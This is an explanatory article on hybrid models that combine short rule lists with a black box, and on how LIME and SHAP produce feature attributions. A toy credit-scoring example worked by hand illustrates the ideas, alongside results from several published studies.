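# LIME and SHAP as a supplement to partly interpretable models, and where imperfect explanations are acceptable

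## What are a partly interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation?

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model that nobody can read directly. A partly interpretable model uses simple rules to decide some cases and passes the rest to such a model. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) suggested combining the two, using LIME or SHAP to explain the predictions for the cases that the rules don't decide. Whether this is a good arrangement depends largely on what people want the explanation for.

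### Black boxes and models a person can read

A machine-learning model learns from past cases to predict new ones, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a lump on a mammogram is malignant. One kind of model, the decision tree, is a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction, and anyone can follow a short one. A random forest combines the predictions of hundreds or thousands of these trees. Each tree is still readable, but no one can keep track of them all at once to work out why the forest predicted that a particular borrower would default.

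The forest is a black box, a model whose route from input to output is too complex for a person to follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret, even if they are simple. Disclosure would end the secrecy, but it would not make a deep neural network simple enough to follow. LIME and SHAP exist to get around that complexity.

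An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read how it reaches each output. Short rule lists, small decision trees and linear formulas with few terms usually qualify. Rudin thinks no all-purpose definition is possible because what counts as readable varies with the field. For data in tables, however, she treats sparsity as a useful measure because people can handle only about seven things at once. Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends more on its size than on its type. Linear formulas are a textbook example of readable models, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, that nobody can make sense of one in which hundreds of features matter.

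A supposedly readable model may not be readable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words. Some researchers had taken those weights as a built-in explanation of the model's output, but later work cast doubt on that.

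Partly interpretable models are for problems where fully readable models predict less accurately than black boxes. Rudin argues that with well-structured data and meaningful features the difference is often insignificant. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, agree that this holds for some problems, mainly those with noisy data, but report in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* that a gap remains for others.

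Writers use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Jacovi and Goldberg use them interchangeably. In *Managing explanations* (2025), written for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" to mean being able to give a person reasons for its output. They note that NIST, the US standards body, roughly reverses these definitions.

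### Letting rules decide what they can

A partly interpretable model, also called a hybrid model, replaces a black box with a simple model on the part of the data where the simple model does as well. The black box may still be the best predictor overall, but Wang and Lin describe it as "overkill" for that part. Replacing it there reduces accuracy little or not at all.

Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, give an example from breast imaging. The system first checks each input against a short list of rules, one of which classifies a mass as benign if its shape is round and its margin circumscribed. A matching rule determines the prediction, and a neural network handles inputs that match no rule. Three rules cover 63% of the test cases, and the combined system is 79% accurate, within one percentage point of the neural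 network alone.

That 63% is the system's coverage, the share of inputs that the interpretable part decides. A system with 0% coverage is a black box, and one with 100% coverage is fully interpretable. Wang and Lin call coverage "transparency", as do Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*. Heile and colleagues instead report a "deferral rate", the share of inputs that goes to the black box.

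An uncovered case is an input that no rule decides. Many uncovered cases are unusual or borderline, but they make up 37% of all cases in the mammogram system. They tend to be harder because training pushes the simple model to keep the cases it handles well and give up those where the black box does better. Heile and colleagues warn that the black box may not do well on them either. Its error rate on the uncovered cases can be more than ten times the simple model's error rate on the cases it kept.

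Frost and colleagues write that when no rule in their system applies, "no explanation is given." They add that such a model may be unsuitable where a regulator demands explanations for everybody. LIME or SHAP would supply the missing explanations.

### A toy lender

An invented example makes the rest easier to check. A lender knows three yes/no facts about each applicant, each written as 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has missed a payment (A), whether they are using a high share of their available credit (B), and whether their credit history is short (C). Its black box turns these into a risk score:

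score = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.40AB

The last term adds 0.40 only when A and B are both 1. C does not appear, so a short credit history has no effect on the score. The black box declines anyone who scores 0.50 or above.

One rule comes before the black box and approves anyone with A = 0 and B = 0. Everyone else goes to the black box. Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have high utilisation, and the two are independent. Each combination then accounts for a quarter of applicants.

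| Missed payment (A) | High utilisation (B) | Black-box score | Decided by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 (not used) | Rule | Approved |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | Black box | Approved |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | Black box | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 | Black box | Declined |

Coverage is 25%. The rule changes nobody's outcome, since the black box would have approved the same people with a score of 0.10, but it gives those applicants a decision they can read.

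The applicant who needs an explanation has A = B = C = 1. No rule covers this person, the score is 0.80, and the lender declines the loan. The formula in this toy example is shorter than a real black box's would be, so that anyone can check an explanation against the actual calculation, which a real lender cannot easily do.

### Explanations that come afterwards

The rule gives the lender nothing to tell this applicant, so the lender has to use a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. *Post hoc* is Latin for "after this", and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes the prediction as coming first and the explanation second. Much of the appeal is that the black box stays the same, so the lender gives up no accuracy.

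A post-hoc explanation can take several forms. An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the black box, either everywhere or near one input. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the output. A true counterfactual for the toy applicant is that with low utilisation and everything else the same, the score would have been 0.30 and the lender would have approved the loan.

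LIME and SHAP both produce attributions. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small surrogate model to the black box's behaviour around the input being explained. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) calls them the two most widely adopted post-hoc methods.

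LIME and SHAP give local explanations, which explain one output for one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while a customer asking about a credit decision wants a local one.

Mixing the two up leads to mistakes even with the toy lender. High utilisation adds 0.30 to the score on average across all applicants, but it adds 0.10 for someone who has never missed a payment and 0.50 for someone who has. The average is correct as a global statement and wrong for every individual applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues point out more generally that a feature can matter across the whole model and hardly at all near a particular input, or the reverse.

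### The rule is the reason, the attribution is a description

When the rule approves an applicant, the lender can say, "We approved you because you have no missed payments and low credit utilisation." This explanation is the decision procedure itself, so it cannot misrepresent how the lender decided.

It is also a sufficient explanation, which means it states a condition and every input that meets that condition gets the same output. This lender never refuses an applicant with a clean record and low utilisation. Frost and colleagues also want sufficient explanations to be simple, because people plan around them. A refused borrower can plan better if told that their utilisation is above 20% than if told that it is exactly 34.12%.

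A system can have readable rules and still lack this property. In some hybrid designs, a separate gate chooses which applicants the rules are applied to. Two people could then both satisfy a rule's condition, but the gate might send one of them to the black box, which could decide differently. Frost and colleagues identify several earlier systems that fail for this reason. In the toy lender, the rule's condition alone determines who goes to the black box, so the problem cannot arise. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) builds its models the same way, so even an uncovered applicant can learn exactly why the case went to the black box, though not how the black box reached its decision.

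The lender can use LIME or SHAP for that, but either one describes a decision that a separate black-box model made. Wang and Lin trace two problems to this separation. The description may not match the black box exactly, and different explainers, or one explainer with different settings, can describe the same prediction differently. Schwartz and colleagues add that users typically do not know how accurate a local approximation is, or how far from the original input it holds. LIME's inventors conceded in their 2016 paper that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model.

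Suppose the lender's tool reports that the missed payment contributed most to the refusal. This is fair to report, since removing the missed payment would lower this applicant's score by 0.60, while removing the high utilisation would lower it by only 0.50. But it is not a sufficient explanation, because someone else with a missed payment and low utilisation scores 0.30 and gets the loan. The report is true, but an applicant who concludes from it that a missed payment always leads to refusal is mistaken about how the lender decides.

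A perfectly clear rule can still be a bad one, for example if it approves people who then default. Rudin stresses that "explanation" here refers to how a model works rather than how the world works.

### Faithful is different from convincing

In the toy lender, C has no effect on anything. Suppose the tool wrongly reports that the short credit history drove the refusal. The applicant would probably believe it, because real lenders do care about credit history and this person's is short.

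Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because whether the explanation is faithful has legal consequences. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, raise the same worry about SHAP and LIME in legal work, where an explanation that looks principled can hide biased or arbitrary patterns.

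Jacovi and Goldberg firmly reject asking people which explanations look right as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model had reached its output.

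Matching the black box's predictions is also limited evidence that a surrogate explains it correctly. Rudin points out that the two can agree almost every time while relying on completely different features. If most of the lender's applicants with short histories also had missed payments and high utilisation, a surrogate built on C alone could match the black box quite well.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a post-hoc explanation can be useful without being completely faithful to the model. An explanation of a complex model necessarily leaves things out, so someone will always be able to find an input where it is wrong. They consider one more such counterexample unproductive, and would rather researchers measured how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or even for particular regions of the input, and asked when that is enough for it to be useful.

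How much an explanation's errors matter depends on who uses it and for what. If an explanation wrongly puts credit history at the top of the list, an engineer at the toy lender can change C, run the model again, and find that the score stays at 0.80. She loses only a few minutes. The refused applicant cannot run the model. He might spend two years building up a longer history and apply again with C = 0, A = 1 and B = 1, and the score would still be 0.80.

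## How is a partly interpretable model built, and how much can its rules decide?

If the rules in a partly interpretable model cover too few cases, the black box still decides nearly all of them, but rules that cover too many lead to mistakes that the black box would have avoided. Developers usually let a training algorithm set the balance by searching for a few short rules that cover as many cases as possible with little loss of accuracy.

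### The Hybrid Rule Set

The model in *Hybrid Predictive Models* (Wang and Lin, 2021) combines two sets of rules with a black box. It applies the positive rules first, so a case that matches any of them gets the positive label, such as "earns more than $50,000", even if it also matches a negative rule. A case that matches only negative rules gets the negative label. The black box labels the cases that match no rule.

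Training looks for the rules that make this quantity as small as possible:

objective = error + α₁ × (number of conditions) − α₂ × coverage

Error is the share of training cases that the whole system gets wrong, including the black box's mistakes. A condition is a single test, such as "no missed payment". The developer sets α₁, the penalty for each condition, and α₂, the reward for coverage. The rules decide every case if α₂ is very large, while a very large α₁ leaves no rules.

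Suppose the toy lender sets α₁ = 0.01 and α₂ = 0.10. None of the rules below changes anyone's outcome, so the error term stays the same and only the other two terms matter.

| Rules | Conditions | Coverage | Change in objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if A = 0 and B = 0 (the lender's present rule) | 2 | 25% | 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005 |
| Approve if A = 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04 |
| Approve if A = 0; approve if B = 0; otherwise decline if A = 1 | 3 | 100% | 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.07 |

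The last set covers everybody and reproduces every decision, so this lender doesn't need its black box. A lender that wrote its one rule by hand could easily miss this.

Real data allow too many combinations of rules to try them all. Wang and Lin first collect candidate rules with a standard rule-mining program and discard the rare ones, which match too few cases to offset the penalty for their conditions. At α₁ = 0.01, a positive rule has to match at least 1% of the training cases. They then start with no rules and add or remove one at a time, aiming about equally often for fewer conditions, more coverage or fewer errors. Early on, they sometimes accept a change for the worse so that the search doesn't get stuck.

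On US census data, two negative rules covered 71.6% of the test cases. One predicts an income below $50,000 for anyone aged 41 or under who has no capital gains, works less than 40 hours a week and is not married to a civilian. The whole system was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for its black box alone.

On some other datasets, increasing coverage reduced accuracy more. In a survey of young people exposed to violence, accuracy rose slightly until the rules covered about 80% of cases, then dropped quickly. In data on shopping coupons and on police stops in New York, accuracy fell steadily as coverage grew.

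### Training the rules before or after the black box

Wang and Lin train the black box first and fit the rules around it. Ferry and colleagues found that all the earlier hybrid methods they reviewed used this order. With this order, a company can keep a black box it already owns, and the training algorithm can substitute a rule where that black box makes mistakes.

Companion rule lists, which Pan, Wang and Hara introduced in 2020, are also built after the black box. The rules have a fixed order, and the black box can take over after any of them, so a list of three rules gives the user three systems to pick from, with increasing coverage. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), training maximises the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which favours lists that do well whichever system the user picks.

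Hybrid Rule Sets and companion rule lists both rely on a partly random search, and Ferry and colleagues found that coverage could change a lot between runs. They tested companion lists on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida used to predict who will reoffend. In half of the runs, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage had to accept about 75%.

Their own method, HybridCORELS, replaces the random search with an exact one and lets the developer set a minimum coverage. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best score any continuation of a list could reach. If that score is worse than the score of the best complete list so far, it skips all the continuations. If the search finishes, it gives the best list for the training data that can be built from the candidate rules with at least that coverage.

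One version of HybridCORELS fits the rules to an existing black box. The other trains the rules first and then trains a black box to specialise in the cases they don't cover. Training it on those cases alone would risk overfitting, which means learning patterns in the training data that don't hold for new cases. Ferry and colleagues therefore train it on all the data but give the uncovered cases more weight. Weighting them about 7.4 times as heavily improved an AdaBoost black box on uncovered test cases in 93% of their experiments. However, the rules have already fixed which cases go to the black box, so they cannot correct its mistakes.

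Overfitting can also distort which cases the rules cover when they are built after the black box. Heile and colleagues point out that a black box may look excellent on some group of training cases only because it has overfitted them. No simple rule can match that apparent accuracy, so the system leaves the group to the black box, which then does badly on similar new cases. To address this, they use a chain of small decision trees, each passing a few cases to the next, with a black box at the end. At each stage they retrain the black box, giving full weight to the cases the trees have not covered and less weight to the others the further they are from the uncovered region.

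### Can a hybrid beat its own black box?

Ferry and colleagues argue that intermediate coverage can give the fewest errors on new cases. Short rule lists can express relatively few patterns, so they are less able to overfit than a black box. But if the rules cover too many cases, the black box has too few left to learn from.

They express this as a limit on the chance of a bad result. Let C be the coverage, M the number of training cases, S the number of simple models that training can choose from, and B the much larger number of possible black boxes. If training finds a system with no errors on the training data, the probability that its true error rate exceeds ε is at most

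B × ((1 − C)e^(−ε) + C)^M + S × (Ce^(−ε) + 1 − C)^M

The full formula has two more terms, which only lower the limit. As coverage rises, the part with B grows because the black box gets fewer cases, and the part with S shrinks because the rules get more. The total is lowest at an intermediate coverage, which Ferry and colleagues call a "sweet spot". More training data moves this point towards higher coverage, and a more complex black box moves it towards lower coverage.

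This is weak support for hybrids. The formula assumes that a perfect hybrid exists and that the developer knows which cases to give to the rules. Ferry and colleagues also warn that the limit is loose and should not be used to derive practical coverage values. At 0% coverage, the term with S equals S, which is far above 1, and a limit above 1 on a probability is uninformative. The formula therefore cannot show that a hybrid beats a pure black box.

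In their experiments on COMPAS, three rules placed before a random forest decided 42.7% of cases, and the hybrid system was 68.1% accurate, better than the forest alone. The gain appeared mainly when they trained the rules first. On two census datasets, hybrids matched the black box's accuracy with rules deciding up to about 70% of cases.

A disadvantage of intermediate coverage is that the rules can decide a much larger share of cases in some demographic groups than in others, which accuracy figures don't show. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, trained thousands of hybrids on COMPAS and two census datasets and compared coverage across age, gender and racial groups. The gaps were largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%. In extreme cases, the rules decided nearly every case in one group and almost none in another.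 In Hybrid Rule Sets trained on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than other racial groups.

In the same range, equally accurate hybrids often differed in whether they sent a particular person's case to the rules or the black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues shrank the group gaps with little loss of accuracy by limiting the difference to five percentage points during training, but this did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary.

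### A greedy algorithm with a guarantee

Frost and colleagues build an ordered list with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available rule at each step and never goes back. The developer supplies candidate rules, a minimum size for each rule and a target coverage. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each candidate rule, find the training cases it matches and the ones it gets wrong.
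2. Ignore any rule that matches too few of the cases still undecided.
3. Among the other rules, choose the one with the lowest ratio of mistakes to matches.
4. Add it to the end of the list and remove the cases it matches.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list reaches the target coverage, then leave all remaining cases to the black box.

Suppose there are 1,000 past applicants. Rule P matches 300 with 6 mistakes (2%), rule Q matches 400 with 10 mistakes (2.5%), and rule R matches 250 with 10 mistakes (4%). P goes first because it has the lowest error rate, and the applicants it matches are removed. Suppose 200 of them also matched Q, which was right about all 200, and none matched R. Q then has 10 mistakes in its remaining 200 matches (5%), while R stays at 4% and goes second. The minimum size excludes a rule that matches only three applicants and happens to be right about all three.

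If some list of k rules covers a share c of the training cases and is wrong on a share b of those it covers, then the algorithm, with suitable settings, is guaranteed to produce a list with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4b. For example, if a list of 5 rules could cover 60% of cases with 2% mistakes, the algorithm's list would have at most 20 rules, cover at least 30% of cases and be wrong on at most 8% of those it covers.

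The proof relies on good rules remaining available until the algorithm has covered c/2 of the cases. Up to that point, at least half of the cases that the ideal list covers are still undecided. The minimum size is c/4k, a quarter of what an ideal rule covers on average. The ideal rules that now fall below it can account for at most a quarter of the ideal list's cases, so the rules that still qualify cover at least another quarter. Even if those cases include all the ideal list's mistakes, their mistake rate is at most 4b. At least one of those rules is no worse than their average, and the algorithm picks the best rule it can find. Each chosen rule covers at least c/4k, so the list never needs more than 4k rules.

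With other settings, for example, the algorithm can guarantee 80% of the ideal coverage if the developer accepts up to 10 times as many rules and 10 times the mistake rate.

The guarantee is more useful as theory than as a forecast. Many users would not accept a fourfold increase in mistakes. The new rules may also be longer, since each can combine up to k of the original conditions, and 20 long rules are much harder to read than 5 short ones. The settings depend on k and c, which nobody knows in advance, so Frost and colleagues chose theirs by trial on held-out data. Still, they found no earlier hybrid method that kept its explanations sufficient and had a guarantee relative to the best possible list.

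### Why the order of the rules matters

A rule may not be a sufficient explanation if a separate gate sends only some of the matching applicants to the rules. Overlapping rules without an order can cause the same problem. Suppose one applicant matches only a refusal rule, and another matches both that rule and an approval rule. If a tie-breaking formula favours approval, the second applicant gets the loan despite meeting the condition the lender cited for refusing the first.

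A fixed order prevents this. The first matching rule always decides, and the black box gets only the cases that match no rule. The explanation then has to include the earlier rules that did not match. In the toy lender's three-condition list (approve if A = 0, approve if B = 0, otherwise decline if A = 1), an applicant declined under the last rule has also failed to match the second, so the sufficient explanation is "You missed a payment and your utilisation is high", not just "You missed a payment".

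These explanations become unwieldy in a long list, since a case that reaches the twentieth rule has not matched any of the first nineteen. For settings where only refusals need explaining, Frost and colleagues propose a list in which every rule leads to refusal. The order of the rules then no longer matters, and any matching rule is a sufficient explanation by itself.

They classify the 2021 version of the Hybrid Rule Set as sufficient, but not HybridCORELS, the method from Ferry and colleagues. That seems too harsh. HybridCORELS uses an ordered list of rules and sends a case to the black box only if no rule matches, so its explanations are also sufficient as long as they include the rules that come before the matching one.

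### How much the rules decided on 13 datasets

Frost and colleagues tested their algorithm on 13 yes-or-no prediction tasks, with datasets ranging from 270 heart patients to 41,188 bank customers. For each task they used the most accurate of four kinds of model as the black box, and they repeated the experiment on 10 random splits of the data into training and test sets. The rules covered 68.6% of test cases on average, with a median of 80.1%.

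They report an average accuracy loss of 0.2 percentage points, though the rounded accuracies they publish give an average closer to 0.3. The loss is small by design, because they used as many rules as they could while keeping the error on held-out data within 0.5 percentage points of the black box's error. Coverage is therefore more informative than the accuracy loss, and it varied greatly.

| Dataset | Task | Black-box accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Coverage | Rules |
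|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.9% | 15 |
| FICO | Credit risk | 72.3% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 28 |
| Mushroom | Poisonous or not | 100% | 100% | 26.5% | 1 |
| Ionosphere | Structure in radar signals | 94.6% | 94.8% | 17.5% | 1 |
| Heart | Heart disease | 82.1% | 81.9% | 12.4% | 1 |

The black box decided about one case in a thousand on COMPAS and about one in sixty on FICO. There seems to be little reason to keep it, since the rules lost almost no accuracy and every decision would be readable without it. The black box is also often wrong on these tasks, which suggests that the data contain few complicated patterns. However, the rule lists are not especially short. A reader might struggle with 28 rules, and dropping some would send more cases to the black box.

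Low coverage is weaker evidence that a problem needs a black box. The heart and ionosphere datasets have only 270 and 351 cases. In a held-out set of fewer than 200 cases, a single extra mistake exceeds the 0.5-point tolerance, so the rules may have stopped early because the datasets were small. On the mushroom data, an ordinary decision tree with 15 leaves covered every case with perfect accuracy, and the "black box" that Frost and colleagues had selected for that dataset was also a decision tree.

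Coverage depends on the form of the rules as well as on the problem. Frost and colleagues also tried a decision tree that sends the cases in its least accurate leaves to the black box. On spam email, the tree covered only 3.2% of cases, against 90.6% for the rule list, but on one of the bank datasets it covered 100%, against 66.6%. A developer who tries only one kind of readable model may greatly underestimate how many cases simple models can cover.

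Within one kind of model, the choice of training algorithm may matter less. Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways of training trees that can pass cases to a black box. The simplest grows an ordinary tree and then checks each leaf. If a leaf holds 100 training cases, of which the tree gets 8 wrong and the black box 3, passing them to the black box avoids 5 mistakes. The algorithm passes them on only if the developer's penalty for leaving 100 cases to the black box is equivalent to fewer than 5 mistakes. Across 15 datasets, this method and two more elaborate ones had error rates within 0.6 percentage points of one another on average. The elaborate methods did better on artificial data in which the black box was much more accurate in some regions than in others.

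### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin and other critics consider the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth. The COMPAS and FICO results support this view, at least for those tasks. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies, one of which also supports it. That study looked at real policy problems and found no direct trade-off. It also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

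The other study covered 16 drug-research tasks and found that black boxes were more accurate than readable models, but by a limited margin. Wang and Lin think that readable models are usually less accurate on complicated tasks. On their coupon data, the best black box was 77.4% accurate and the best readable model 67.8%. Readable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small were significantly slower.

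Real datasets support both sides, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule. The two sides also disagree about what counts as readable. In Wang and Lin's data on young people exposed to violence, the most accurate model was a linear formula, at 90.9% against 90.4% for the best black boxes. A linear formula is a type of interpretable model, but this one had 303 terms, and Wang and Lin regard it as practically a black box.

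A smaller formula caused the same difficulty in their study of cardiovascular disease. It had 19 terms and ranked patients by risk better than some of the hybrids. It was also readable for every patient, so anyone willing to read 19 terms had no reason to choose those hybrids unless they wanted rules they could check without arithmetic. Developers therefore need to settle how large a model their users will read, and test the best model within that limit, before they conclude that they need a black box.

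## How do LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers?

In their general forms, LIME and SHAP run the black box on altered versions of an input, record the scores, and turn those scores into one number per feature, without using the model's internals. The toy lender example is small enough to do both calculations by hand. The refused applicant has a missed payment (A = 1), high utilisation (B = 1) and a short credit history (C = 1), and the black box gives a score of 0.80.

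### LIME fits a simple formula near one input

Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the input in yes/no components that a person can understand, which need not be the features the black box uses. Each component might be the presence of a particular word in a text, or a patch of similar pixels in a photograph that LIME can turn grey. The toy lender's three facts are already in yes/no form.

LIME then works as follows:

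1. Make many copies of the input and change some components of each copy at random.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple surrogate to the outputs, usually a linear formula with few terms, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
5. Report the coefficients of the formula as the attributions.

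In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the surrogate g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates it near the input, π is the set of weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For a linear surrogate, the error and the weights are

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original input, z is a copy and D is the distance between them. The width σ determines what counts as "near". With a small σ, only copies that closely resemble the original have much influence.

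The penalty Ω limits the surrogate to K features, a number the user picks. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. They then fit the selected features' coefficients by ordinary weighted regression.

The toy lender has only eight possible inputs, so sampling is unnecessary. If D² is the number of changed facts and σ is about 0.85, each change multiplies an input's weight by 0.25.

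| A | B | C | Facts changed | Weight | Black-box score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.784 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.784 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.364 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.264 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.30 | 0.364 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.20 | 0.264 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.10 | −0.156 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.0156 | 0.10 | −0.156 |

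The best linear formula for these weights is

surrogate = −0.156 + 0.52A + 0.42B

LIME would therefore report 0.52 for the missed payment, 0.42 for high utilisation and 0 for the short history. The surrogate gives this applicant a score of 0.784, close to the true 0.80, but it gives someone with neither problem a negative risk score when the true score is 0.10. A linear formula cannot express the extra 0.40 that the black box adds only when A and B occur together, so it spreads that amount over the two coefficients and compensates with an intercept that is too low.

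Different weights give different attributions. If all eight inputs count equally, the slopes are 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B. As σ shrinks towards zero, they approach 0.60 and 0.50, which is exactly how much this applicant's score drops when one problem is removed and the other is kept. Every value between 0.40 and 0.60 is a correct LIME answer for the missed payment at some width. The order of the two features happens to stay the same here.

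Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the user the result. This check is useful, but the toy surrogate would pass it easily because it accounts for about 95% of the weighted variation in the scores. The applicant's own row carries just over half of the total weight, while the two rows with negative scores together carry 4%.

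The choice of components can also hide what the black box is doing. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Turning patches grey cannot reveal that the model relies on the sepia tone, because the tone covers the whole image.

Most lending data contain numbers as well as yes/no facts. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the standard software divides each numerical feature into four bins at its quartiles, and the surrogate uses only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original. If the top bin for utilisation starts at 70%, the surrogate cannot distinguish an applicant at 71% from one at 99%, even if the black box treats them very differently. The software also needs training data, or a summary of them, to generate realistic copies, as *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes.

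With random copies, even C could receive a small coefficient by chance. More copies reduce this problem. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* derives a formula for the values the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. These values still depend on the width and the bins, which the user has to choose however many copies are used.

The computing time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the black box. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

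### SHAP divides up a difference

SHAP starts by comparing an input's score with an average score. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*. The average patient has a risk of 10% and a particular patient has a risk of 15%. SHAP might attribute +2 points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication, which add up to the 5-point difference.

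It divides the difference with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for splitting a group's earnings among its members according to what each one adds. SHAP treats the features as the members and the difference in scores as the earnings. If M is the number of features, the attribution for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in it. The value v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in that average when feature i also becomes known. The factorials give the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if all the features are revealed in random order. The attribution is therefore the average change from adding feature i over all possible orders.

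Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in absent features with values from background data, a set of example inputs. To find the toy lender's average score when only A is known, SHAP keeps the applicant's A = 1, takes B and C from each background applicant in turn, runs the black box on each combination, and averages the scores.

Suppose half of the background applicants have missed a payment, half have high utilisation, and the two are independent.

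| Facts known about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| A | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.80 |

Learning C never changes the average, so only the order of A and B matters. If A comes first, it adds 0.20 and B then adds 0.25. If B comes first, it adds 0.15 and A then adds 0.30. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.25 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C. Together with the baseline of 0.35, these add up to the score of 0.80.

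For the same missed payment, LIME gave 0.52 and SHAP gave 0.25. Both are correct because they measure different things. LIME's coefficient estimates how much the score changes with the missed payment for applicants similar to this one, while SHAP's attribution is the missed payment's share of the gap between this applicant's score and the average. Removing the missed payment would lower the score by 0.60, so a reader who took SHAP's 0.25 as a forecast of that change would underestimate it by more than half.

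### Why this formula and no other

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP by three properties that they think attributions should have:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline and the attributions add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is already missing from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its attribution does not fall.

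They prove that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley's formula has all three properties once someone has defined the model's output for each subset of known features. LIME's usual weights don't satisfy local accuracy, as the surrogate's 0.784 in the toy example illustrates.

Some popular methods lacked consistency. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) built two small trees that predict illness from fever and cough. Cough has a larger effect in the second tree, yet several standard importance measures assign it less importance there.

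Shapley's original theorem uses different conditions, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists as four axioms. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency). Features that always add the same amount must get the same share (symmetry). A feature that never adds anything must get zero (dummy). When two models are summed, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in the separate models (additivity, which Sarpong and Commey state in slightly more general form).

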